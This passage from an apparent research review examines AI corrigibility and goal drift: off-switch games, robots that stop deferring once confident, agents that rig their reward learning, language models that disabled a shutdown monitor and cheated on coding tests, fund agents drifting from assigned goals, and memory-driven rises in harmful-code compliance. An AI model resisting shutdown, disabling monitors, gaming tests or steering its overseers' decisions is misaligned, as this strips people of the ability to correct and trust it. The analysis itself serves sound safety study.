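On this view, the realistic robot is free to take Route 2. It gathers A on the first day, as its original goal requires, and then B for the next nine days, as its new goal requires.

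This claim is about what rationality forbids. Discussing the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, Southan stresses that he is not predicting that AI systems will abandon their goals. He accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational, and denies only that giving it up is irrational.

One critic in that discussion replies with a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. According to the timing argument, she may leave the button alone. The critic answers that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall, knows that keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one, and chooses not to take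 that means. That choice is what makes her irrational, so it doesn't matter that she fails to finish the wall only later, after she has lost the goal.

The paper anticipates this reply and calls it the "delay objection". Southan and colleagues agree that it would normally be irrational for an agent to deprive itself now of the means it will later need to achieve its goal. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian throws away her brushes, she will still want a blue wall tomorrow and will be unable to paint it. If she lets the goal go, she will never fail to achieve a goal she still has. Southan gives a similar answer about someone who has the goal of eating cake whenever it is offered, drops that goal, and then declines a slice. Declining is a failure by the standard of her old goal, but she no longer has that goal.

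The critic seems to be right, at least when the goal is about the world. Marian wants the wall to be blue, not just to avoid failing at whatever goal she currently has. The wall will stay unpainted whether she loses her brushes or loses interest. The exception would make sense if her aim were "finish whatever I still want to finish", and some human projects are like that. For example, someone who gives up learning the trombone because she no longer enjoys it hasn't necessarily defeated any purpose she had.

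The exception may also be too broad. A destroyed agent has no goals, so it too never fails to achieve a goal it has at the time. If the timing argument shows that an agent may rationally give up its goal, it seems also to show that the agent may rationally let itself be destroyed, even if it could easily have prevented this and its goal depends on its survival. Someone who already doubts that rational agents must protect themselves might welcome this result, but for others it is a reason to think the exception is flawed.

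Step 4 also assumes that an irrational agent must be irrational at some particular moment. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum rejects this for ends that people pursue over time. As Andreou (2023) describes his view, someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A writer who takes each day off for a sensible reason and never finishes her book is an example. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she isn't irrational on either of them. Andreou doesn't discuss the timing argument, so this is only a possible reply to it.

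The objection still limits what we can predict from intelligence alone. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion distinguishes two sums an agent could maximise. One adds up the value of future states by the values the agent has now, and the other adds up the value of each state by the values the agent will have then. These are essentially the realistic and the hedonistic agent. The realistic agent protects its values, while the hedonistic agent would like values that are easier to satisfy, and either could be very good at maximising its own sum. Southan agrees that advanced AI systems may plausibly be realistic agents, perhaps because humans roughly are. But that is a claim about which systems people are likely to build, and it needs evidence about those systems.

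How far ahead an agent plans also affects whether it keeps its goal. Another critic considers a paperclip maker that looks only at the next step and can choose between two actions. Both produce ten paperclips, but one also changes its goal to making cakes. The paperclip maker is indifferent between them, although it judges everything by its present goal. If it plans two steps ahead, it will usually prefer to keep the goal, because an agent that wants cakes probably won't make paperclips at the second step. But if it has run out of wire and can't make paperclips at the second step anyway, it will make no fewer paperclips over the two steps by changing its goal.

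## An assistant that is uncertain what its user wants

A realistic agent resists correction because it judges its future by its current goal, which a correction would replace. One proposed remedy is to make the agent's final goal whatever its user wants, which should never need correcting. The agent then learns what the user wants, as the heating controller did from its owner's complaints. If the user reaches for the off switch, that is also evidence of what the user wants, so the agent may have a reason not to interfere.

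### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can take an action immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's score is the value of the result to the human. The human knows this value but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it.

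Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the off switch alone and waits for a human who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10. Waiting is therefore worth 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof follows a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. This requires the human's choice to carry information. If lightning pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act.

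### How deference fades

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time and the robot is 99% sure the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth about 9.4, so the robot acts without waiting for the human.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
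| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If p is the robot's probability that acting is right and e is the human's error rate, acting is worth 10 × (2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10 × (p − e). A robot that leans toward acting therefore waits only while it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of what the human wants will wait only for a human who never errs. They don't think this is always a fault, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

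A learning robot can cross the threshold after a single answer. Suppose it starts with a 60% probability that an action is good, asks, and gets permission from the human who errs 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises to 96.6%. If the same action comes up again, the robot acts without asking, because neither answer would change what it does. A refusal would only cancel out the earlier permission and return the probability to 60%, where the robot would still rather act than switch off.

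One approval is enough here because the robot assumes the action has the same value each time. But people change their minds. If the robot allowed a 10% chance that the user's wishes had changed since the approval, and went back to 60% in that case, its overall probability would be 93% and it would ask again. So how long the robot keeps deferring depends on how it models the user as well as how much it has learned.

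A fixed error rate is also too simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who errs more often when less is at stake. In their formula, someone who errs 5% of the time over a value of 10 errs about 43% of the time over a value of 1. When the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve, they find that

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of its belief. S measures how steeply, on average, the human's probability of giving permission rises with that value. C is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and the first term goes to zero, but the second term does not, because the human still sometimes overrides a correct guess.

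A designer could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but the robot would then be less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Other sources of information

In the game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human. Suppose it could also disable the switch and look up the answer in the user's old messages, with an error rate of 1%. At a probability of 60%, this is worth 5.9 and waiting is worth 5.5, so the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this problem, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as a further condition on deference, in addition to the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes related work in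 which private information leads even a well-aligned agent to resist shutdown.

The robot also has to represent its uncertainty explicitly. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a version in which the robot learns from the human's choices between options. They prove that if the human is imperfectly rational, a robot that makes a single best guess about her utility, as an ordinary neural network does, will not reliably stay under her supervision.

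They also describe how a robot can trust its user's judgment too little. Someone with two options she can't compare, such as a job near her parents and a job abroad, may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can always rank her options will treat the reversal as an error and trust her decisions less, including a decision to switch it off. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they can't choose.

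### A robot with the wrong model of its user

People need an off switch most when something else has failed, which may be the robot's model of the user. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the robot can choose a safe option worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two values are equally likely, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. The robot is properly uncertain about θ, but it doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong.

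The risky option is worth 2 or 54 under the faulty formula. Both are better than the 0 for shutting down, so the robot has no reason to stop, whatever it learns about θ. In the 5% of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, the robot ignores the shutdown order and the human loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so she loses on average whatever she does.

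Carey then makes the robot shut down on command whatever it believes. The human can now order the safe option and press the switch if the robot heads for the risky one. She gets 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route around the place where the switch works, it takes it, and the loss returns. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because then it shuts down even when its formula is correct. A reward that exactly offsets what the robot would lose by shutting down works only as long as avoiding the switch reduces the robot's reward.

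The off-switch game theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human are correct, so Carey's example doesn't contradict it. But the example is a serious objection to using uncertainty as the only safeguard. More evidence normally corrects a bad estimate, but it can't correct the faulty robot's, because the robot's model contains no possibility in which it ought to stop. Carey would prefer a shutdown module that is small enough to verify and keeps working when the rest of the program is wrong.

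*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of agents that care about human preferences. It argues that such an agent will treat a shutdown request as a credible signal of what people want, and that the risk of catastrophe will often make it want to comply. Carey's robot was meant to be such an agent, but it isn't one in the 10% of cases where it has the wrong formula.

### Learning the right goal and losing deference

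*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two robots, each of which can act or ask the human to choose for it. The robots are unsure which of two sets of payoffs applies and how often the human decides correctly. In the paper, the pair is corrigible if the only stable outcome is for both to ask.

When neither robot's best move depends on the other's, the results resemble those for one robot. Both ask while they are uncertain and the human is reliable. But if one set of payoffs works like rock-paper-scissors, a robot can become more willing to ask as the human gets less reliable. In a simpler version with one robot and an opponent, any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make the robot ask a perfectly reliable human. Asking a human who chooses at random is never better than acting alone.

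In the paper's appendix, Dable-Heath and colleagues consider what would happen if the robots kept learning. They propose storing the robots' beliefs about the payoffs with a Dirichlet distribution, which uses the same kind of pseudo-counts that the preference learners used for their goals. They expect the robots to converge on the human's true preferences and, if the human sometimes errs, to stop being corrigible. They didn't run this learning process, but based their prediction on the games they had already solved, in which robots that are nearly certain act alone. The prediction is plausible, since the arithmetic for a single robot gives the same answer.

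They compare a machine that makes coffee good enough for everybody with one that learns to make the best coffee for its owner. The second is more useful, but what it learns may lead it to stop accepting supervision. They suggest limiting how far such machines can move from their initial beliefs.

This loss of deference doesn't require value drift. The robot's aim is still to do what its user wants, and it may have learned correctly what that is. If its estimates are right, bypassing the user even produces better results on average. But a robot with Carey's sign error is just as confident, so the user can't tell which robot is right by asking each how sure it is.

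### Steering the evidence

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The goal of becoming a banker is easy to satisfy and worth 10, while the goal of becoming a doctor is worth only 1.

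They call a learning process **riggable** if the agent can change the goal it should expect to end up with by choosing how to act. A process is **uninfluenceable** if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover the goal but can't affect it. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Which kind of process the child has depends on what the parents will say:

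| What the child knows in advance | Kind of learning | What the child's choice of parent affects |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Which answer counts, but not the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | The goal itself |

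The middle case can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess and gives it the goal of winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that reverses the goal but not the colour. The chance of getting the goal "white wins" is 50% whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that takes the action will always have the goal of losing its own game, which is much easier than winning.

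Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid world, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and every move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives each career goal a probability of 50%. The researchers count the mother's answer as correct.

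In one set-up, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". If it asks, it will have the doctor goal and can earn less than 1. If it doesn't ask, the money is worth half of 10, or 4.9 after a 0.1 penalty for the move. So it takes the money and avoids asking, even though it can predict exactly what it would learn. By the correct goal it scores −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope.

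In another set-up, the agent knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". It walks to the mother, hears the answer it already knew, and then goes back for the money, scoring 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would get by taking the money at once. When it knows neither answer, it asks the father because he is nearer. It expects to score 5.2, but its average score under the correct goal is 2.45.

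The proposed fix is to define the goal by what the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default plan. In the experiments, the default is to walk straight to the mother, so the correct goal is whatever she would say. An agent that already knows her answer gains nothing by avoiding her. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an agent told to pursue the goal that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the goal itself. Doing so no longer helps if its instructions refer to what the person would have written if nobody had turned the agent on.

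This solution requires the designer to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. It also conflicts with wanting to correct the agent later. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". The agent can then try to steer the overseer's future decisions.

Their definitions also apply to agents that learn preferences from their own outcomes. Such an agent's choice of where to go can affect which preference it acquires, so the counting rule is usually riggable, although the agents on the frozen lake didn't plan to exploit this. A controller in a house with a permanently broken boiler can't affect the temperature, so its learning is uninfluenceable, but it still learns to prefer cold rooms. Uninfluenceable learning prevents an agent from steering the evidence, but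 it doesn't ensure that the evidence is related to what the user wants.

An assistant may also be able to change what its user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares its formal definitions with current practice. It finds that common ways of training recommender systems and reward models most resemble objectives that reward an AI system for influencing people's preferences or for keeping those preferences from changing.

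### Ranking deference above the task

A designer can also make an agent defer without relying on its uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward it for waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights on these scores are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure on a higher-priority score.

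Suppose we leave out the middle three and give deference a weight of 50 and the task a weight of 1. The robot's deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone. If the robot is 99% sure and the human errs 5% of the time, as before, acting scores −50 + 9.8 = −40.2 and waiting scores 50 + 9.4 = 59.4. The robot would wait even if it were completely certain.

Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy is always to wait, no matter how often the human makes mistakes or what each side knows. By the same reasoning, the self-driving car would wait for the toddler's permission. The ranking makes the agent defer to whoever the program treats as the human, so the designer still has to choose the right person. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent need not benefit the human, though in this design it does if the human reliably stops actions that are worse than shutting down. An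 agent that always waits also has little autonomy, a problem that Dable-Heath and colleagues raise about agents that constantly ask for supervision.

The guarantee for many rounds allows for errors in learned values and limits the probability of a safety failure in proportion to those errors. But it is narrow because its proof assumes that each safety margin is larger than everything at stake in later rounds. With the five weights in descending order, this is possible only if the agent values each round less than a ninth as much as the one before. An agent with a long project would normally have to value the future far more than that.

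The ranking also has to stay intact, so Nayebi would build the five values in permanently and copy them into any new agents the system creates. The guarantee no longer applies if an attacker overwrites them. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Benavoli and colleagues also model the instruction to shut down as infinitely more important than the task, so no task could be valuable enough to outweigh it.

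### Accepting changes from the right source

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines a goal as corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid updates that arrive through designated channels. Only these updates count as corrections, and the agent may still protect its goal from other changes.

Hudson's method can turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. Suppose reaching a target is worth 10, but the direct route crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. Going directly is worth 10 if the agent refuses any request and 5 if it accepts them. Taking a detour to a button that disables the requests is worth 9. Hudson lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, then scores every action as if the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. If the bonus is 0.1, going directly and accepting scores 10.1, while the detour scores at most 9.1. The agent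 considers only the score of its present action, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal for later.

One grid-world test had two kinds of shutdown tile, only one of which was a designated channel. The agent was supposed to accept requests from that kind and disable the other. Agents trained with Hudson's method usually did both, whereas agents with ordinary training, extra rewards for updates or hard-coded acceptance almost never did.

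Hudson also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. The rate fell to 1% when their instructions described the corrigible version of the goal. They still cheated about 92% of the time, so accepting a shutdown did not make them pursue a better goal. Hudson used only instructions, not training, and expects training to make the behaviour more robust.

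### Is drift a form of corrigibility?

It is tempting to think that people can easily correct an agent whose goal changes easily. The agents so far suggest otherwise:

| Agent | What changes its goal, or its estimate of the goal | When it accepts a correction from its user |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learner that counts its own outcomes | Whatever happens to it | When the correction outweighs its other experience |
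| Assistant uncertain what its user wants | Evidence about the user | While it trusts the user's judgement more than its own |
| Nayebi's agent | Learning about the task, if the designer allows it | Always, while the ranking stays intact |
| Hudson's agent | Updates through designated channels | Whenever the update uses such a channel |

The preference learner changes its goal most readily, but like the heating controller, it would need another rule to give its owner's corrections special weight. If that rule is also a learned preference, it can drift too. Suppose an agent keeps pseudo-counts for what happens after a stop command, starting with 9 for stopping and 1 for carrying on. A loose wire then blocks the next twenty commands, which changes the counts to 9 and 21 and lowers the agent's preference for stopping from 90% to 30%. When somebody repairs the wire, the agent has a reason to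 prevent the command from working, even though nobody taught it to resist and its original task may not have changed.

Learning can also strengthen the disposition. If all twenty commands had worked, the preference for stopping would have risen to 97%. *The Veto Variable* describes a similar argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that corrigibility could become stable if training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown. Whether this happens would depend on how often the agent receives corrections and whether they take effect. A system that works well may receive very few.

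An agent can therefore drift without being corrigible, as the hole-seekers did. An assistant also loses its corrigibility without drifting when it becomes sure of what its user wants, so checking that an agent still has its original goal doesn't show whether it will still accept a correction. To test that, an overseer would have to give the agent an instruction that conflicts with its current estimate of the goal, and repeat the test as the agent learns.

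## Language-model agents that depart from an assigned goal or keep learning after release

A language-model agent has no explicit preference distribution, so studying one can test the drift argument only by analogy. Its goal lies partly in written instructions and partly in dispositions that training has built into its parameters, and nobody can look up how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. Its context, the text that the model reads before each response, is the closest thing it has to pseudo-counts. The context begins with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by a record of what the agent has done and observed. This record keeps growing while the instructions stay the same length.

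Researchers call a language-model agent's measured departure from its assigned goal "goal drift". Goal drift may fall short of value drift, because it can end as soon as someone clears the agent's context. An agent can also depart from its instructions through confusion or incompetence, without acquiring a new goal.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Every quarter the agent bought and sold stocks, some of which suited its assigned goal and others the rival goal. It also received stakeholder emails and news articles that argued for the rival goal, but none directly told it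 to switch. Once an agent began to favour the rival goal, it also received articles praising the fund's strategy.

To score drift, the researchers compared each run under pressure with a run of the same model without it. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. They averaged 20 such pairs, counting a pair as zero if the agent did better under pressure. Chance can therefore produce a small positive score. An agent that did ten percentage points worse in half the pairs and ten points better in the other half would score 0.05 without any real tendency to drift.

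The scores were often far too large to be due to chance. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 quarters, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt included a few more sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other.

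Some of the drift under the simple prompt may have come from a reasonable reading of the job. A human fund manager who kept hearing from pension trustees and colleagues that the fund should change course might conclude that the people she worked for had changed their minds. Whether this is value drift depends on who was entitled to direct the fund, and the simple prompt didn't specify that. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for military agents. There is no standard criterion yet for telling whether an agent has rightly changed its priorities after receiving new intelligence or is pursuing a misreading of its commander's intent.

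In a harder test, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then switch to its real goal, cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). All the models drifted more after longer profit phases, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

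Arike and colleagues tried to find out why a long profit phase had this effect. They first replaced the phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. Then they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's responses with random strings. Drift rose with the number of strings, which suggests that the agent was continuing whatever pattern of behaviour was in its context. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

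The random strings also show a weakness in the score. An agent that copies gibberish can't buy stocks, so it gets the maximum score for drift even though it isn't pursuing a rival goal.

### Taking over another agent's record

If agents continue the pattern in their context, a bad enough record might lead even a reliable agent to depart from its goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues tested this in the same simulated fund in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). They used GPT-4o-mini and several newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without "thinking" (reasoning at length before answering). The study finished in February 2026, so its results may not hold for models released since.

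Their measure looks at one quarter at a time:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget

An agent with all its money in suitable stocks scores 0, one with 20% in unsuitable stocks scores 0.2, and one with all of it in unsuitable stocks scores 1. The measure isn't cumulative, so an agent that drifts and then corrects itself can return to 0.

Menon and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. When the assigned goal was profit, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to it through 30 quarters of direct pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. They then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted toward green stocks and had each of the newer models continue it for ten more quarters. The system prompt still gave profit as the only goal, but several of the models that had resisted direct pressure continued buying green stocks.

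In another experiment, each model continued from its own record of pursuing profit for 15 quarters, after the researchers edited the system prompt to change the goal to minimising emissions. They counted a model as having adopted the new goal if its average drift from the profit goal over the next ten quarters was above 0.8. The table compares four of the models across the three experiments.

| Model | Under direct pressure | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | After its own record, with the goal reversed |
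|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept the goal | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | Kept the goal | Typically identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | Kept the goal | Took up the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Kept the goal | Took up the drift | Kept the old goal |

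The takeover had a milder effect on some models. In a version where GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 quarters on an environmental sub-goal and then failed to switch to profit, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the green ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget. But an agent that states the right goal and invests new money accordingly, without selling old stocks, seems to have kept its goal and carried it out badly. The prompt's wording also mattered, since GPT-5-mini recovered completely from an inherited record only when the prompt explicitly included existing investments in the budget.

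### Inferring a goal or continuing a pattern

A model that continues from a long record of actions can infer its goal from the prompt and from what it appears to have been doing. If it treats the record as evidence of its goal, its reasoning resembles that of the lake agent, which fell into holes and concluded that it liked them.

Suppose a model initially assigns a 95% probability that the prompt describes its real goal, profit, and treats each green purchase in the record as 1.5 times as likely if the real goal is environmental. The prompt gives odds of 19 to 1 for profit, but eight green purchases multiply the odds in favor of the environmental goal by about 26, so the model should now consider that goal slightly more likely. Like the lake agent's calculation, this one treats each observation as independent evidence. If the earlier agent made one green purchase under pressure and then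 repeated itself, the eight purchases provide little more evidence than one.

The reversal experiment shows two ways to resolve a conflict between the prompt and the record. After the prompt changed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking wrote in one run, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate," and sold its high-emission stocks. It had followed its earlier mandate correctly, but it trusted the new prompt and concluded that the record was a mistake. Without thinking, the same model consistently kept pursuing profit, as if the record showed its goal.

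The models that failed this test kept their old goal after someone entitled to change it had done so, which is not value drift. Qwen3-235B gave up its assigned goal in the takeover and ignored a new one in the reversal. A tendency to continue the record would explain both, so we shouldn't take its persistence in the reversal as evidence that it was protecting a goal.

The behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Flash needs another explanation, because the model followed the record in one experiment but not in the other. It ended up with the environmental goal both times, and again in a separate test with a system prompt to maximise profits and a user message to minimise emissions. A mild leaning toward environmental goals would fit all three results, and Menon and colleagues mention existing preferences as one possible cause of drift. The leaning can't be very strong, since the model kept to the profit goal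 under direct pressure.

That separate test also suggests that drift is not just a failure to prioritize the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, which fits their resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it was one of the models most easily led by an inherited record.

Simple copying remains the main alternative to the idea that an agent infers its goal from its conduct. Copying more easily explains the drift that Arike and colleagues found with random strings. Such strings contain no information about whether a fund should pursue profit or lower emissions, so a model that was only inferring its goal should have ignored them. A better test would be to tell a model that another agent, with a different goal, produced the record. A model that had been inferring its goal from the record should then stop following it, but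 one that merely copies might continue.

Other kinds of drift have different causes. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the intention is missing from the later context and cases where the goal is still there but the model loses track of what the goal refers to. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how software that compresses a long context can silently erase information. Neither loss explains the takeover results very well, since the prompt was still in place and several models could state the goal. *The Horizon Gap* also reports a Bayesian account of teams of agents, in which each agent's general expectations about its own behaviour, acquired in training, outweigh the weak evidence in its prompt, so agents with different roles act almost identically.

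Menon and colleagues repeated their experiments in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Patient deaths and warnings pressured the agent to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, all except Qwen3-235B recovered well. Each experiment had only five runs, so it's hard to say why, but the researchers suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Many people would also want an agent to abandon the assigned goal, so a low drift score here indicates obedience rather than good judgement.

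### Drift that levels off

Drift in a conversation could in principle slow down and stop. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured drift at each turn as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for behaviour consistent with the goal. The same quantity serves as the risk term in expected free energy.

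In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in formal academic prose, while new instructions asked it to be more conversational or add a personal anecdote. In another, the model played a customer with a fixed aim, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. The divergence fluctuated in both tasks but did not keep growing. When the researchers restated the customer's aim at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's aim and character on a scale of 1 to 5. With the reminders, its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4.

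Dongre and colleagues explain the levelling-off with a model in which something pulls the agent back whenever it strays too far. If D is the divergence at one turn, they estimate

average change by the next turn = a + b × D

A negative b means that high divergence tends to fall. The divergence should settle where the change is zero, at −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a is 29.2 and b is −1.43, so it should settle at 20.4.

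| Model | b without reminders | Settling level | b with reminders | Settling level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

These estimates are weak evidence for a restoring force. If the divergence at each turn were random and unrelated to the turn before, b would be about −1, because an unusually high value would on average be followed by an ordinary one. Three of the six estimates are very close to −1. The last estimate, −2.44, also contradicts the model, because a divergence one unit above the settling level would be followed by one 1.44 units below it and then one about 2 units above, with the swings continuing to grow. The reminders raised the estimated settling level for LLaMA-3.1-70B but lowered it for the other two.

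The data support the simpler finding that drift doesn't keep growing within a short conversation, but they don't establish whether it would stay level over hundreds of turns. As with pseudo-counts, drift can level off without anything pulling the agent back toward its goal.

An agent can also score as stable when it had the wrong goal from the start. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave models personas with values taken from survey profiles and had them hold repeated conversations. By its strict measure, values drifted in only 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's. Yet the simulated population had the wrong mix of values, because many personas that were supposed to hold moderate views moved toward one end of the scale. The study measured drift from each persona's first two conversations, so a persona that started with the wrong values and kept them would count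 as stable.

### Memories that outlast the conversation

A developer can undo any change in the agent's behavior in these experiments by clearing the context. That is not enough if the agent saves notes about its experience and reads them before later tasks. Using notes this way is a form of continual learning, even though the model's parameters stay fixed.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of ordinary software problems for three rounds, without practising anything harmful, and summarised the strategies it found useful. In a separate test, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this work and 54.4% with its own summaries in the context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

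This is a large change, but it isn't clear that the agent acquired a new goal. The summaries may have put it in the habit of solving whatever coding problem it saw, or distracted it from the risks. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9%. This one-sentence instruction recovered about a quarter of the loss, which suggests that at least part of the problem was how the agent used its memories.

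They also ran an experiment much closer to the grid-world case. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds and kept a record of its customer ratings. The researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed safe until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with success.

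One accident seems to have changed what the service agent did from then on, as with the lake agent's first fall. Unlike the lake agent, the service agent learned from customers' ratings, which are supposed to measure success. If it had always aimed for high ratings, it had found a better way to get them, and its goal had not changed. The company would still lose money, because ratings were never quite what the company wanted. One scenario with ten queries at a time is weak evidence that such collapses are usually sudden.

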